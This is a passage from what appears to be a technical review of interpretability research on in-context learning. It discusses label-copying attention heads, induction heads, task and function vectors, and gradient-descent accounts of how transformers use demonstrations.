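| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.92 |
| 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 0.73 |

Both parts grow with size, but R grows faster. A model could therefore start to follow flipped labels through a gradual change in the balance between R and P, without acquiring a new mechanism. Accuracy would drop below chance once R usually exceeded P.

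However, R doesn't measure the strength of one fixed circuit. At 4B, R is 2.87 nats, while the margin with arbitrary labels is about 1.6. Ordinary words may be easier to copy, which would raise both margins and therefore R. Gao and Gao found that many more heads mattered when the label was a word. Some of these heads attended to the same matching labels in prompts with symbols but had little effect there.

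They emphasise the brakes, the heads that held down P, to explain the trend. Removing these heads individually raised P by a total of 1.7 nats at 0.6B and 4.0 at 8B, and this total rose with each increase in model size, as did the flipped-label margin. But the summed effect of the readers also rose with each increase, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and four model sizes are too few to tell which of the two matters more. The search also included 640 heads in the two larger models and only 288 in the two smaller ones, so the larger models' totals could include more heads.

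Instruction tuning made R and P about two and a half times larger in Qwen3-4B, raising R to 7.30 and P to 6.75. The balance between them hardly changed. The heads that Gao and Gao had identified in the base model still carried most of R.

It is less clear where word meaning enters the computation. Gao and Gao describe it as entering in the late layers, outside the label-reading heads. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) instead reports that in Llama and Pythia models, the semantically correct answer appears in the middle layers and the demonstrated labels override it in later layers. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

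### Conflicting demonstrations

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found that one wrong demonstration among eight affected Qwen3 and Llama 3 models more than it would if the models took a simple vote. The models had to infer an arithmetic operator from examples or learn the meanings of invented words. Corrupting a single demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new answers followed the operator in the corrupted example.

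Jiao and colleagues identified early and middle heads that attended unevenly to the demonstrations and whose output changed sharply after a corruption. They also found late heads that reduced support for the correct answer. Ablating five to ten heads of either kind improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, though usually by less than 5%. Ablating random heads reduced accuracy.

Gao and Gao suggest that their brakes determine which label prevails when demonstrations conflict. Jiao and colleagues didn't test those heads, and the two late heads they single out in Qwen3-4B are not among that model's five strongest brakes. Their tasks also require the model to infer a rule, and the answer to a new sum may not appear in the prompt. They show that a vote is a poor description of some in-context learning, but they don't test how conflicting labels compete in classification.

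### How complete the circuit is

To test whether they had found all the important heads, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified at the query position and replaced the outputs of all the others with values from other prompts. The label tokens ran normally, so this tested how the model reads the memory but not how it builds it. With 79 heads kept, Qwen retained 59% of its margin for rare labels and 49% for symbols.

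They then screened further heads with word labels and enlarged the set to 189, about a sixth of all the heads in Qwen. With symbols, this set produced a margin of 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. Random sets of the same size did much worse than the intact model, so the chosen heads matter. But the enlarged set doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because its margin is more than twice as large. It leaves out heads that normally oppose the answer. The result is better evidence that these heads can retrieve labels than that they fully explain the model's behaviour.

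The result also depends on the replacement values. An early version took them from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of labels, which made the 79-head set appear to exceed the intact symbol margin by 0.49 nats. With a properly matched prompt, the set fell 0.28 nats short. Gao and Gao report this correction and several failed predictions, including one that at most ten more heads would matter in the last layers, where the search found 37.

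No independent replication or detailed criticism seems to have appeared yet, although the code is public. The causal tests mostly cover two classes, short texts and up to twelve demonstrations, in models with at most eight billion parameters. Gao and Gao used more classes mainly to fit the softmax law. Repeating the key and query patches with four or more classes would test whether the heads still match within a small subspace when one direction can no longer separate all the classes.

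## Small transformers trained to classify in context

Gao and Gao's small trained network developed a gate only when its training data penalised copying. They could show this because they trained the network from scratch and chose all its training data. Such experiments can establish that ordinary training produces a mechanism such as label copying, and which data lead to it, but not that a pretrained language model uses it. A synthetic task often has only one or two good solutions, whereas a model trained on ordinary text may have many ways to label an example. Researchers therefore still have to test for the mechanism in the large model by patching and ablation.

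### The abrupt appearance of induction heads

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, trained a minimal attention-only network to label an item that follows a series of labelled items. Such a network can look the label up in the prompt (in-context learning) or recall it from training (in-weights learning). Earlier work had linked the balance between the two to properties of language, such as a large vocabulary and burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur soon after it appears. Reddy reproduced these effects and traced in-context learning to the formation of an induction head. A two-parameter model of the head reproduced its sudden appearance, which Reddy attributed to nonlinear steps nested across layers.

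Reddy tracked internal quantities during training as the head formed, which gives correlational evidence. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training instead. Their prompts contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of those characters. The labels came from a set of five and changed at random between prompts, so memorising them did not help. The network had two attention layers and no MLP layers.

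Accuracy first settled at 50%, above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. The network had learnt to choose one of the two labels in the prompt, but not to match the images. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label. The network also handled characters and label pairs that were absent from its training data.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Accuracy was about 98% after removing the strongest head, and also after removing the other seven and keeping only that one. Ablating one head at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered much. The same problem could affect ablations in pretrained models, where many heads also seem to contribute to the same function.

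### Three parts that depend on each other

To find out why the change was so sudden, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed some of the network's activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, from the first step of training, and watched how the rest learnt. They identified three parts:

- a first layer that copies each image's content to the label after it;
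- a match between the query and that content in the second layer;
- a copy of the matching label to the output.

Their toy model explains how three parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a plateau together. In its simplest form, each part has a strength, a, b or c, and the circuit works when their product is 1. The error and the rate at which training increases a are

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial a}=(1-abc)\,bc$$

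If all three strengths start at 0.1, the rate is 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about ninety times faster. Each part gets little training signal until the other two are partly in place, and then all three improve quickly.

The network behaved similarly. The transition took about 200,000 training steps when the network had to learn every part, and about 75,000 when it started with a finished first layer. When only copying was left to learn, the error fell smoothly with no plateau. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, and increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. This is good evidence that matching and copying are separate skills, as the label-copying hypothesis assumes.

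The matching was easy, however, because most of these experiments used a single image of each character, which made the query identical to one of the images in the prompt. The network could solve the task with the strict kind of induction head, which finds an exact repetition, without learning what different members of a class have in common.

### Exact copies make similarity easier to learn

In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case, where the network must match different images of the same class. They trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on sequences of eight labelled images and a query. In 10% of the sequences, the query's class was missing from the prompt, so the network had to rely on memory. In the other 90%, the prompt contained either three different images of the query's class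 or three exact copies of the query image. Each test prompt contained two labelled images from each of four classes absent from training.

On handwritten characters, the network learnt to classify in context whether or not the training prompts contained exact copies, but copies made it more accurate and made the ability fade less during training. A single copy was enough to produce these benefits. On three harder datasets, two of object photographs and one of textures, the network learnt to classify new classes in context only when the training prompts contained exact copies.

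Bratulić and colleagues explain this by how the parts of the circuit depend on each other. A head that moves an image's content to its label is useless until the network can judge similarity, and judging similarity is useless until the content has been moved. With exact copies, something close to a test for identity is enough at first, and that is easy to learn. The head can then form, and the network can go on to learn a broader measure of similarity. In their attention maps, a clear previous-token head appeared only in the network trained with copies.

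These maps fit the explanation but don't prove it. Copies also make the prompt a more reliable guide than memory, which alone could favour in-context learning. Bratulić and colleagues report that making the labels harder to memorise, for example by adding classes, encourages in-context learning. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the extra characters only slowed learning, because memory didn't help there. Clamping a finished previous-token head and then leaving out the copies would test whether the copies matter mainly because they help that head form.

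Ordinary text repeats words and phrases exactly, so language models get this help without anyone adding it. Across the checkpoints that Gao and Gao examined, OLMo-2 also learnt to copy repeated labels before it could match by class. This order is consistent with the earlier skill leading to the later one, but doesn't show that it did.

### How task diversity decides between mechanisms

A network that can find the answer in its prompt may instead learn to recognise the task and use an answer stored in its weights. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied what determines which method a network learns in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. These probabilities are listed in a table called a transition matrix. Each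 training sequence came from one of K fixed chains with ten states, and the network had to predict the next state.

The network can make good predictions in two ways. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over the states that followed them, which works for any chain. A task recognition head, as Gibson and colleagues call it, averages information about neighbouring states over the whole sequence to produce a task vector that identifies one of the K familiar chains. The last MLP layer then combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the right probabilities. Task recognition needs a shorter sequence than induction, but in these networks it fails on unfamiliar chains.

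| Number of training chains | Mechanism that the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Task recognition, without an induction head |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | An induction head first, then task recognition |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head, which remains |

The upper threshold is an extrapolation, because the switch to recognition takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches it.

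Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction head takes about as long to form. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, had also used the speed of learning to explain whether a network memorises or generalises. The upper threshold seems instead to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a reduced model, it grew about exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions.

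A similar pattern occurs in classification, which, unlike the Markov chain task, uses labelled demonstrations. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, limited the number of labelling rules in a small network's training data. With two rules, the network memorised them from the start. With 4, 8 or 16, it learnt to use the prompt and then gradually stopped using it. With 512 or more, it was much more likely to keep using the prompt.

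### Patching a recognised task

Gibson and colleagues tested the recognition mechanism by moving the output of the second attention layer from a sequence generated by chain B into a sequence generated by chain A. The network then made predictions according to B's transition matrix.

This result distinguishes a task vector from a copied answer. Suppose chain A usually moves from state 1 to state 2, while chain B usually moves from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 5. The sequence from A ends in state 1, and the sequence from B ends in state 4. If the vector patched from B's sequence into A's identifies chain B, the network should apply B's rule to state 1 and predict 3, whereas a copied answer should lead it to predict 5. The network used B's matrix to predict from A's current state, as it should with a task vector, which is evidence that it had not simply copied an answer.

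The reduced model also weakens a common argument for induction heads, which is that a network must be copying from its prompt if it succeeds on a new task. The model had no induction head, yet it could predict unfamiliar chains if it had trained on enough different chains and its task vector had about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten transition matrix.

### One attention layer as a step of gradient descent

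A different line of theory describes in-context learning as training that happens in the network's activations while its weights stay fixed. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that one softmax attention layer can give the same answer as a simple classifier after one such step on the demonstrations.

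Their proof assumes one layer with one head, and inputs that all have length one. It also assumes that each token contains both an input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head. The simple classifier has a weight matrix $W$, gives the classes the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(W^\top x)$, and starts from $W = 0$.

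At the start, the classifier gives each of the C classes the probability 1/C. The standard measure of error for classification then has the gradient $x_i(\tfrac1C\mathbf 1-y_i)^\top$ for demonstration i, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. A step of size η on the average over n demonstrations gives

$$W=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i\Big(y_i-\frac1C\mathbf 1\Big)^\top$$

The scores for the query $x_q$ are $W^\top x_q$. The term with 1/C adds the same amount to every class, so the softmax cancels it, and the prediction is

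$$\hat y_q=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)\Big)$$

Each demonstration adds to its label's score in proportion to the dot product between the demonstration's input and the query. An attention layer without a softmax can compute these scores.

The next step replaces the dot product with a Gaussian kernel of width σ, which amounts to training the same classifier on a richer set of features. As in the earlier comparison with kernel regression, inputs of equal length make this kernel a constant times $e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$, the exponential that softmax attention computes before it divides by the total. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a learning rate that changes with the prompt, which gives

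$$\hat y_q=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(c\sum_i a_i y_i\Big),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{x_m^\top x_q/\sigma^2}}$$

The sum is the similarity-weighted vote from the start of this account, and the constant c sets how confident the answer is.

In a small example, one "foo" demonstration is identical to the query and three "bar" demonstrations are at 60 degrees to it. The dot products are 1 for "foo" and 0.5 for each "bar". The totals in the table omit the kernel's constant factor.

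| Measure of similarity | Total for "foo" | Total for "bar" | Share for "foo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ² = 1 | 2.72 | 4.95 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian kernel, σ² = 0.1 | 22,026 | 445 | 0.98 |

With the dot product or a wide kernel, three moderately similar demonstrations together outweigh one perfect match. A narrow kernel gives the perfect match nearly all the weight. Attention without a softmax has no kernel width for training to adjust.

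To test whether training finds this solution, Dragutinović and colleagues used prompts with 100 labelled points on a sphere and five classes, drawn afresh for each prompt. In five dimensions, the trained softmax layer's predictions nearly matched the formula's, as did their sensitivity to small changes in the query. The match was less close in ten dimensions, where training had not finished.

In a minority of runs, the layer instead attended to the demonstrations furthest from the query and subtracted their labels. This happened more often with few classes, as one would expect, since ruling out one of two labels leaves only the other. Attention to the wrong label is therefore not always a failure to match, so a test for label copying has to check both where a head attends and what it writes.

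### Subspaces of training tasks

None of these results explains why a network would compare inputs in only a few dimensions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give one possible reason, for regression instead of classification. Each prompt lists inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i=w^\top x_i$ plus noise, where the vector w is the rule for that prompt. The rules used in training come from several low-dimensional subspaces, which together span q dimensions. The model is a single attention layer without a softmax, and its prediction has the form

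$$\hat y_q=\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,(x_q^\top M x_i)$$

where M combines the query-key matrix with a scale. The inputs vary independently with variance one, so the average of $y_i x_i$ approaches w as the prompt gets longer, and the prediction approaches $x_q^\top M w$. To predict well in training, M has to leave every rule in the training span unchanged. The best M ignores directions outside the span, because no training rule uses them.

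Assuming an optimal model and very long prompts, Kwon and colleagues prove that noise is the only remaining error when a rule lies anywhere in the span, even if training never included such a rule. Under the same assumptions, if the rules come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the expected squared error grows by $q\sin^2\theta$.

Suppose there are three coordinates, and each training rule uses only the first or only the second. If a prompt uses the rule (3, 4, 0), which combines the two, the model still correctly predicts 3 + 4 = 7 for the query (1, 1, 1). With the rule (3, 0, 4), the correct answer is also 7, but the model predicts 3 because M discards the third coordinate.

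A six-layer GPT-2 network behaved as the theorem predicts. After it was trained on rules that spanned ten of twenty coordinates, its error on long prompts was close to zero throughout the span but stayed high outside it. Kwon and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which is a strong conclusion to draw from small networks and artificial functions.

They also argue that training is faster when the subspaces partly overlap. The network learns the shared directions first and then learns the rest quickly, which shortens the slowest stage by up to 17%. This estimate assumes a relation between the growth of shared and separate directions, though their simulations agree with it.

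The matrix M compares inputs only along directions that some training task needed, so low-dimensional matching can result from the training data. This fits Kuang and colleagues' finding that regression needed heads nearly as wide as the inputs, since their tasks used every coordinate. But the subspace here covers the rules of all the training tasks together. In the example, the model still compares inputs along the second coordinate when a prompt needs only the first. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how one model could compare sentiment in one prompt and topic in another.

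### Gradient descent or retrieval

The derivation by Dragutinović and colleagues shows that one step of gradient descent from zero and a similarity-weighted vote can be the same formula. Their trained network closely matches this formula, which supports both descriptions equally. The two descriptions make different predictions only when the details change.

One such detail is the division by the total, which makes confidence in the vote depend only on how the labels near the query are split. With a fixed learning rate, the scores grow when many demonstrations lie close to the query, and the classifier becomes more confident. Dragutinović and colleagues found that the two methods were nearly equally accurate, but the fixed rate gave a higher error because its confidence was less well suited to each prompt. Their varying rate corrects this, but it depends on the query, which an ordinary step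 of training on the demonstrations would not use. Retrieval therefore seems the more natural description of this result.

The difference between fitting a function and averaging outputs is clearer in regression. If the inputs 1 and 2 have the outputs 1 and 2, a line fitted by gradient descent predicts 3 for the input 3, while a weighted average of the outputs can't exceed 2. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2 network that had almost no error on long prompts with twenty coordinates, where few demonstrations lie close to the query. A single average over the outputs could hardly be that accurate, so the network probably fitted a linear function, though not necessarily by gradient descent. This doesn't show whether networks also fit a function in classification, where the answer is usually one of the labels in the prompt.

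For classification, a better test would use the second step of gradient descent. After the first step, each demonstration contributes in proportion to its remaining error, $y_i-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the classifier's current prediction for it. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that demonstration adds only 0.1 to the label's coefficient, but if the probability is 0.2, it adds 0.8. Changing one demonstration's label would change these predictions, and so change how much the other demonstrations contribute, whereas in a simple vote, where the attention weights depend only on the inputs, it would change only that demonstration's own contribution. This test needs a deeper network, because the one-layer network can take only one step.

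## Answers that cannot be copied from the prompt

A head that copies labels can only produce an answer that already appears in the prompt. In many in-context tasks, the correct answer doesn't appear there. Given a few countries paired with their capitals, for example, a model can name the capital of another country. Even in classification, a model may use the meanings of the labels to choose the right one without finding a matching demonstration.

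### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones from the task's own set lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. With two classes, a vote over matching labels would do no better than guessing on such prompts.

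Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the demonstration texts with unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The models evidently needed to see what kind of text they were labelling and which labels were possible, and could then rely on what they had learnt in training. But Min and colleagues paired the English words with the texts at random, so this test doesn't measure how well the models learn arbitrary labels that follow a rule.

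GPT-2 and GPT-J were often no better than guessing in classification when they predicted the label directly, even with correct labels, so their performance could not fall much. The pairing of inputs and labels also mattered more when every label was wrong. GPT-J's classification score then fell by nearly ten points, although it was still higher than without demonstrations. Later and larger models can follow flipped labels, so insensitivity to the pairing isn't a general property of in-context learning.

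### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured task recognition, which relies on knowledge from training, separately from task learning, which uses the pairing of inputs with labels in the prompt. In GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, task recognition alone did better than guessing but didn't improve with model size or more demonstrations. Task learning appeared as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations.

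The distinction between task recognition and task learning reconciles the random-label result with the experiments on "foo" and "bar". Label copying is a proposed mechanism for task learning, so a prompt that needs only task recognition provides little evidence about it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is correlated with worse in-context performance.

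### Separate heads for the label set and the right label

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for task recognition and for task learning. Their method starts from the model's final matrix, which has one vector $w_y$ for each label word y. The vectors for all of a task's labels span a space they call the task subspace. This subspace relates to what a head writes into the output, unlike the matching subspaces in earlier sections, which relate to what it compares.

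Let a be a head's output at the query position, P the projection onto the task subspace, and y* the correct label. Each head gets two scores:

$$\mathrm{TR}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{TL}=\frac{\text{average over } y\neq y^*\text{ of } a^\top(w_{y^*}-w_y)}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

The recognition score (TR) is high when a head writes strongly along the label words' vectors, whichever label it favours. The learning score (TL) is high when most of what the head writes along those vectors favours the correct label over the others. Two hypothetical heads show the difference in a task whose two label vectors are perpendicular and have length one.

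| Output along the right and wrong labels | TR score | Gain in the right label's lead | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3.61 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 1.41 |

The weaker head gets the higher learning score, although it adds less to the right label's lead. The score depends on the direction of a head's output but not its size, so a high-ranking learning head may have little effect on the answer.

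Yang and colleagues mainly used Llama 3 8B, seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt. They computed the scores on 50 queries per dataset and took the top 3% of heads for each. The recognition heads attended more to the demonstration labels than other heads did, and they overlapped strongly with induction heads. The learning heads attended mainly to the query's own text.

This fits poorly with the label-copying hypothesis, which predicts that the heads that select the right label attend to matching labels. But the labels were ordinary words, so a head can detect that a review is favourable and directly make "positive" a more likely output. This is one of the bypass routes that Cho and colleagues described.

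When Yang and colleagues ablated the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the task's labels, correct or not, fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Ablating the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but this share by only about 10%, so the model still usually gave a valid label. The two groups clearly differ, but part of the result follows from the definitions, since removing heads that write strongly along the label words should make those words less likely.

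Ablating the learning heads made little difference when the letters of the demonstration texts were scrambled, as expected when there is no mapping to learn. It still lowered accuracy when the labels were arbitrary, such as "0" and "1", whereas ablating the recognition heads had little effect on accuracy with these labels. If the recognition heads copied whatever labels the prompt contained, removing them should have lowered accuracy here too. Many of them may favour particular words, or other heads may take over when the labels change.

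The learning heads' effect with arbitrary labels also needs explaining, because the query's text doesn't indicate that "0" means negative. These heads might identify the query's class, which later heads then use to retrieve the label. Two heads in Gao and Gao's study of Qwen have that role, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the learning heads do.

Across the 21 pairs of datasets, the top recognition heads overlapped more than the top learning heads, which varied widely. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use common heads to recognise a label set and more specialised heads to learn each mapping. But the learning heads would also overlap less if their scores were noisier. Comparing the top heads from two halves of the same dataset would show how much of the variation comes from the tasks rather than from noise.

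### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel et al., 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) independently found activations that make a model perform a task without demonstrations. Todd et al. make what they call a function vector by running the model on many prompts for the same task, averaging each selected head's output at the query position, and summing the averages. They then add this vector to the residual stream of a prompt that contains only a query.

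If the vector is an average over prompts that pair countries with capitals, adding it to a prompt that contains only "Japan" should make the model answer "Tokyo". The average covers many different queries, so it can't contain the answer to this one. It has to identify the relation, and later layers have to apply that relation to "Japan".

Yang and colleagues built task vectors from their two groups of heads. In classification without demonstrations, vectors from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the usual in-context level, while vectors from the learning heads helped much less. Averaging puts the learning heads at a disadvantage because their outputs favour one label on some queries and the other label on the rest, so much of their contribution cancels out. But when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, a language model judging sentiment and coherence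 gave higher ratings to reviews written with the learning-head vectors than to those written with the recognition-head vectors.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored induction heads by their attention on repeated random sequences. To score a head for function vectors, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the task, and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose.

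The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Ablating one group could therefore also remove some of the other group's function.

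To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated one group while protecting the top 2% of the other. They used 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap between the two groups grew with model size. Without the protection, ablating induction heads had reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

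They also repeated the ablations using Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much prediction error falls over the course of a text. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this measure than function-vector heads did. The two lines of research had partly disagreed because they measured different abilities.

Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion about labelled examples. When they ablated a few induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B, performance on language tasks dropped close to what the models achieve without demonstrations. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads. That is plausible, but neither model was among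 the twelve they tested, and InternLM2-20B is nearly three times the size of their largest.

Their result is also weak evidence against label copying, mainly because only a few of the 45 tasks in their full list, including SST-2 and AGNews, have a small fixed set of labels that a head could copy from matching demonstrations. In the translation, antonym, plural and capital tasks, the demonstrations rarely contain the answer. In others, such as picking the animal from a list, the answer is in the query.

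The scores could also miss a label-copying head. A head that matches by class may score poorly on random sequences, which test exact matching. If it copies "positive" for half the queries and "negative" for the other half, its average output would not favour either label, so it would also score low on the function-vector test. The readers in Gao and Gao's circuit could therefore fall outside both groups.

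In training checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler skill from which the function-vector skill develops. Removing induction heads during training would test this.

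### Separating the task from the pairings

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, used patching to try to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of particular pairs. Kim calls the type of task, such as matching names with sports, a schema, and a single pair, such as Tim with basketball, a binding. When Kim patched the output of a late MLP layer from a prompt about foods into one about sports, the predictions shifted towards food words in every trial. To move a binding, Kim patched the whole residual stream at the query position from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired him with tennis. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases.

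Kim calls this a double dissociation, which would require one intervention to change the schema but leave the binding alone, and another to do the reverse. But the two tests differ in several ways at once. In one, any shift towards food words counted as success, while the other required an exact answer. The binding patch also replaced everything at the query position, including whatever the MLP layers had written about the task. It was applied after layer 22 of 24, where the residual stream may already contain the chosen answer.

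A small error analysis is more relevant to copying. In 11 failures on a separate test, the model gave the answer from another demonstration eight times and never gave the answer it preferred without demonstrations. Kim calls these eight errors recency bias, but the definition includes copying from any wrong demonstration, not just the latest. Copying may therefore interfere with tasks like these, but eight cases from one small model are weak evidence.

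### When the correct label is absent

Pure retrieval can't produce the correct label when the prompt doesn't contain it. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered some prompts of this kind correctly, so retrieval can't be its only method.

*Beyond the Induction Circuit* (Zhao and Inoue, 2025) used small attention networks and artificial data to study how a model might give an answer that it cannot copy from the prompt. Each input was a mixture of 16 attributes, each with one of 16 values. The demonstrations showed which attribute the task was about, and the network had to report the query's value for that attribute. In a similar task with words, the demonstrations might pair people with their occupations, and the network would have to give a new person's occupation, even if no demonstration mentioned that occupation.

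They didn't force the correct label to be absent, so their accuracies cover prompts with and without it. With four demonstrations and 16 equally common labels, the correct label appears in about 23% of prompts. A model that copied the correct label whenever it appeared, and otherwise guessed among the labels not shown, would score about 29%. Chance is 6.25% for a network that knows the 16 possible labels, so accuracy well above chance doesn't by itself rule out copying.

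The effect of additional demonstrations is better evidence against copying. With twelve demonstrations, the same copier would score about 60%, because the correct label would appear more than half the time. Zhao and Inoue found that additional demonstrations barely improved their one-layer network. A single attention layer also can't form an induction circuit. The network seems to have used the demonstrations to identify the attribute, then read that attribute from the query.

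A network with two layers and eight heads was much more accurate. After a sudden improvement during training, its attention shifted from the demonstration inputs to a label, even on a prompt where no label was correct. Zhao and Inoue call this generalised induction, but they don't explain how it produces the right answer. When they changed the clusters that defined the attribute values, the one-layer network's accuracy fell almost to chance. It could output values it had learnt in training but not new ones, so this ability resembles task recognition more than task learning.

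### Adding a constant

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model has to infer a constant k from the demonstrations and add it to the query. After "12→19" and "40→47", for example, the answer to "65→" is 72. The demonstrations contain this answer only if one of them uses the same input. The model also cannot infer k from the query alone, because every task uses the same range of inputs. On prompts with five demonstrations, inputs from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30, Llama 3 8B Instruct got 87% right.

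They located the relevant heads in three steps:

1. For each head h and each k, they averaged the head's output at the last arrow over 100 prompts. Call this average $h_k$.
2. They added the weighted sum $\sum_h c_h h_k$ to the residual stream of a prompt that contained only a query, a third of the way through the network.
3. They adjusted the weights $c_h$, between 0 and 1, to make the correct sum as likely as possible, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero.

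Only 33 of the 1,024 heads kept a weight above 0.2, and the rest fell below 0.01. The plain sum of the 33 heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy without any demonstrations, compared with 31% for 33 heads chosen one at a time by the method of Todd and colleagues. The weights also worked for five values of k that Hu and colleagues had left out of the fitting.

Some heads might only cause the model to answer with a number. To separate these from the heads that carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced $h_k$ with its average over all values of k, one group of heads at a time. With thirty heads fixed at their averages, the remaining three, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, were enough for 79% accuracy. These three heads identify the constant, but later layers still have to add it to the query, and the study doesn't show how.

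Each of the two heads in layer 15 could also do the task alone when Hu and colleagues multiplied its output by five or six, with accuracies of 83% and 85%. The two heads evidently carry much the same information, and both are needed mainly to make their combined output strong enough. By contrast, amplifying three of Gao and Gao's label readers didn't make up for the loss of the others.

The three heads also mattered in ordinary prompts with five demonstrations. Replacing their outputs with averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to three random heads from the 33 nearly always left accuracy at 86% or more. But 43% is still far above chance, so other parts of the network must also carry information about k.

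### Six directions for one number

For each of the three heads, Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the thirty vectors $h_k$. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six in each head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. Thirty vectors can vary in at most 29 dimensions, so the reduction to six dimensions is smaller than the head dimension of 128 suggests. Each head has its own six directions, so the three together could use up to eighteen.

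Within the six dimensions, they found directions along which the activation rises and falls regularly as k increases. Along a direction with period T, the activation follows a cosine of $2\pi k/T$, shifted by a constant. The periods were 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. This table shows how such directions can separate the digits of k, with the shifts set to zero for simplicity.

| k | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 50 |
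|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
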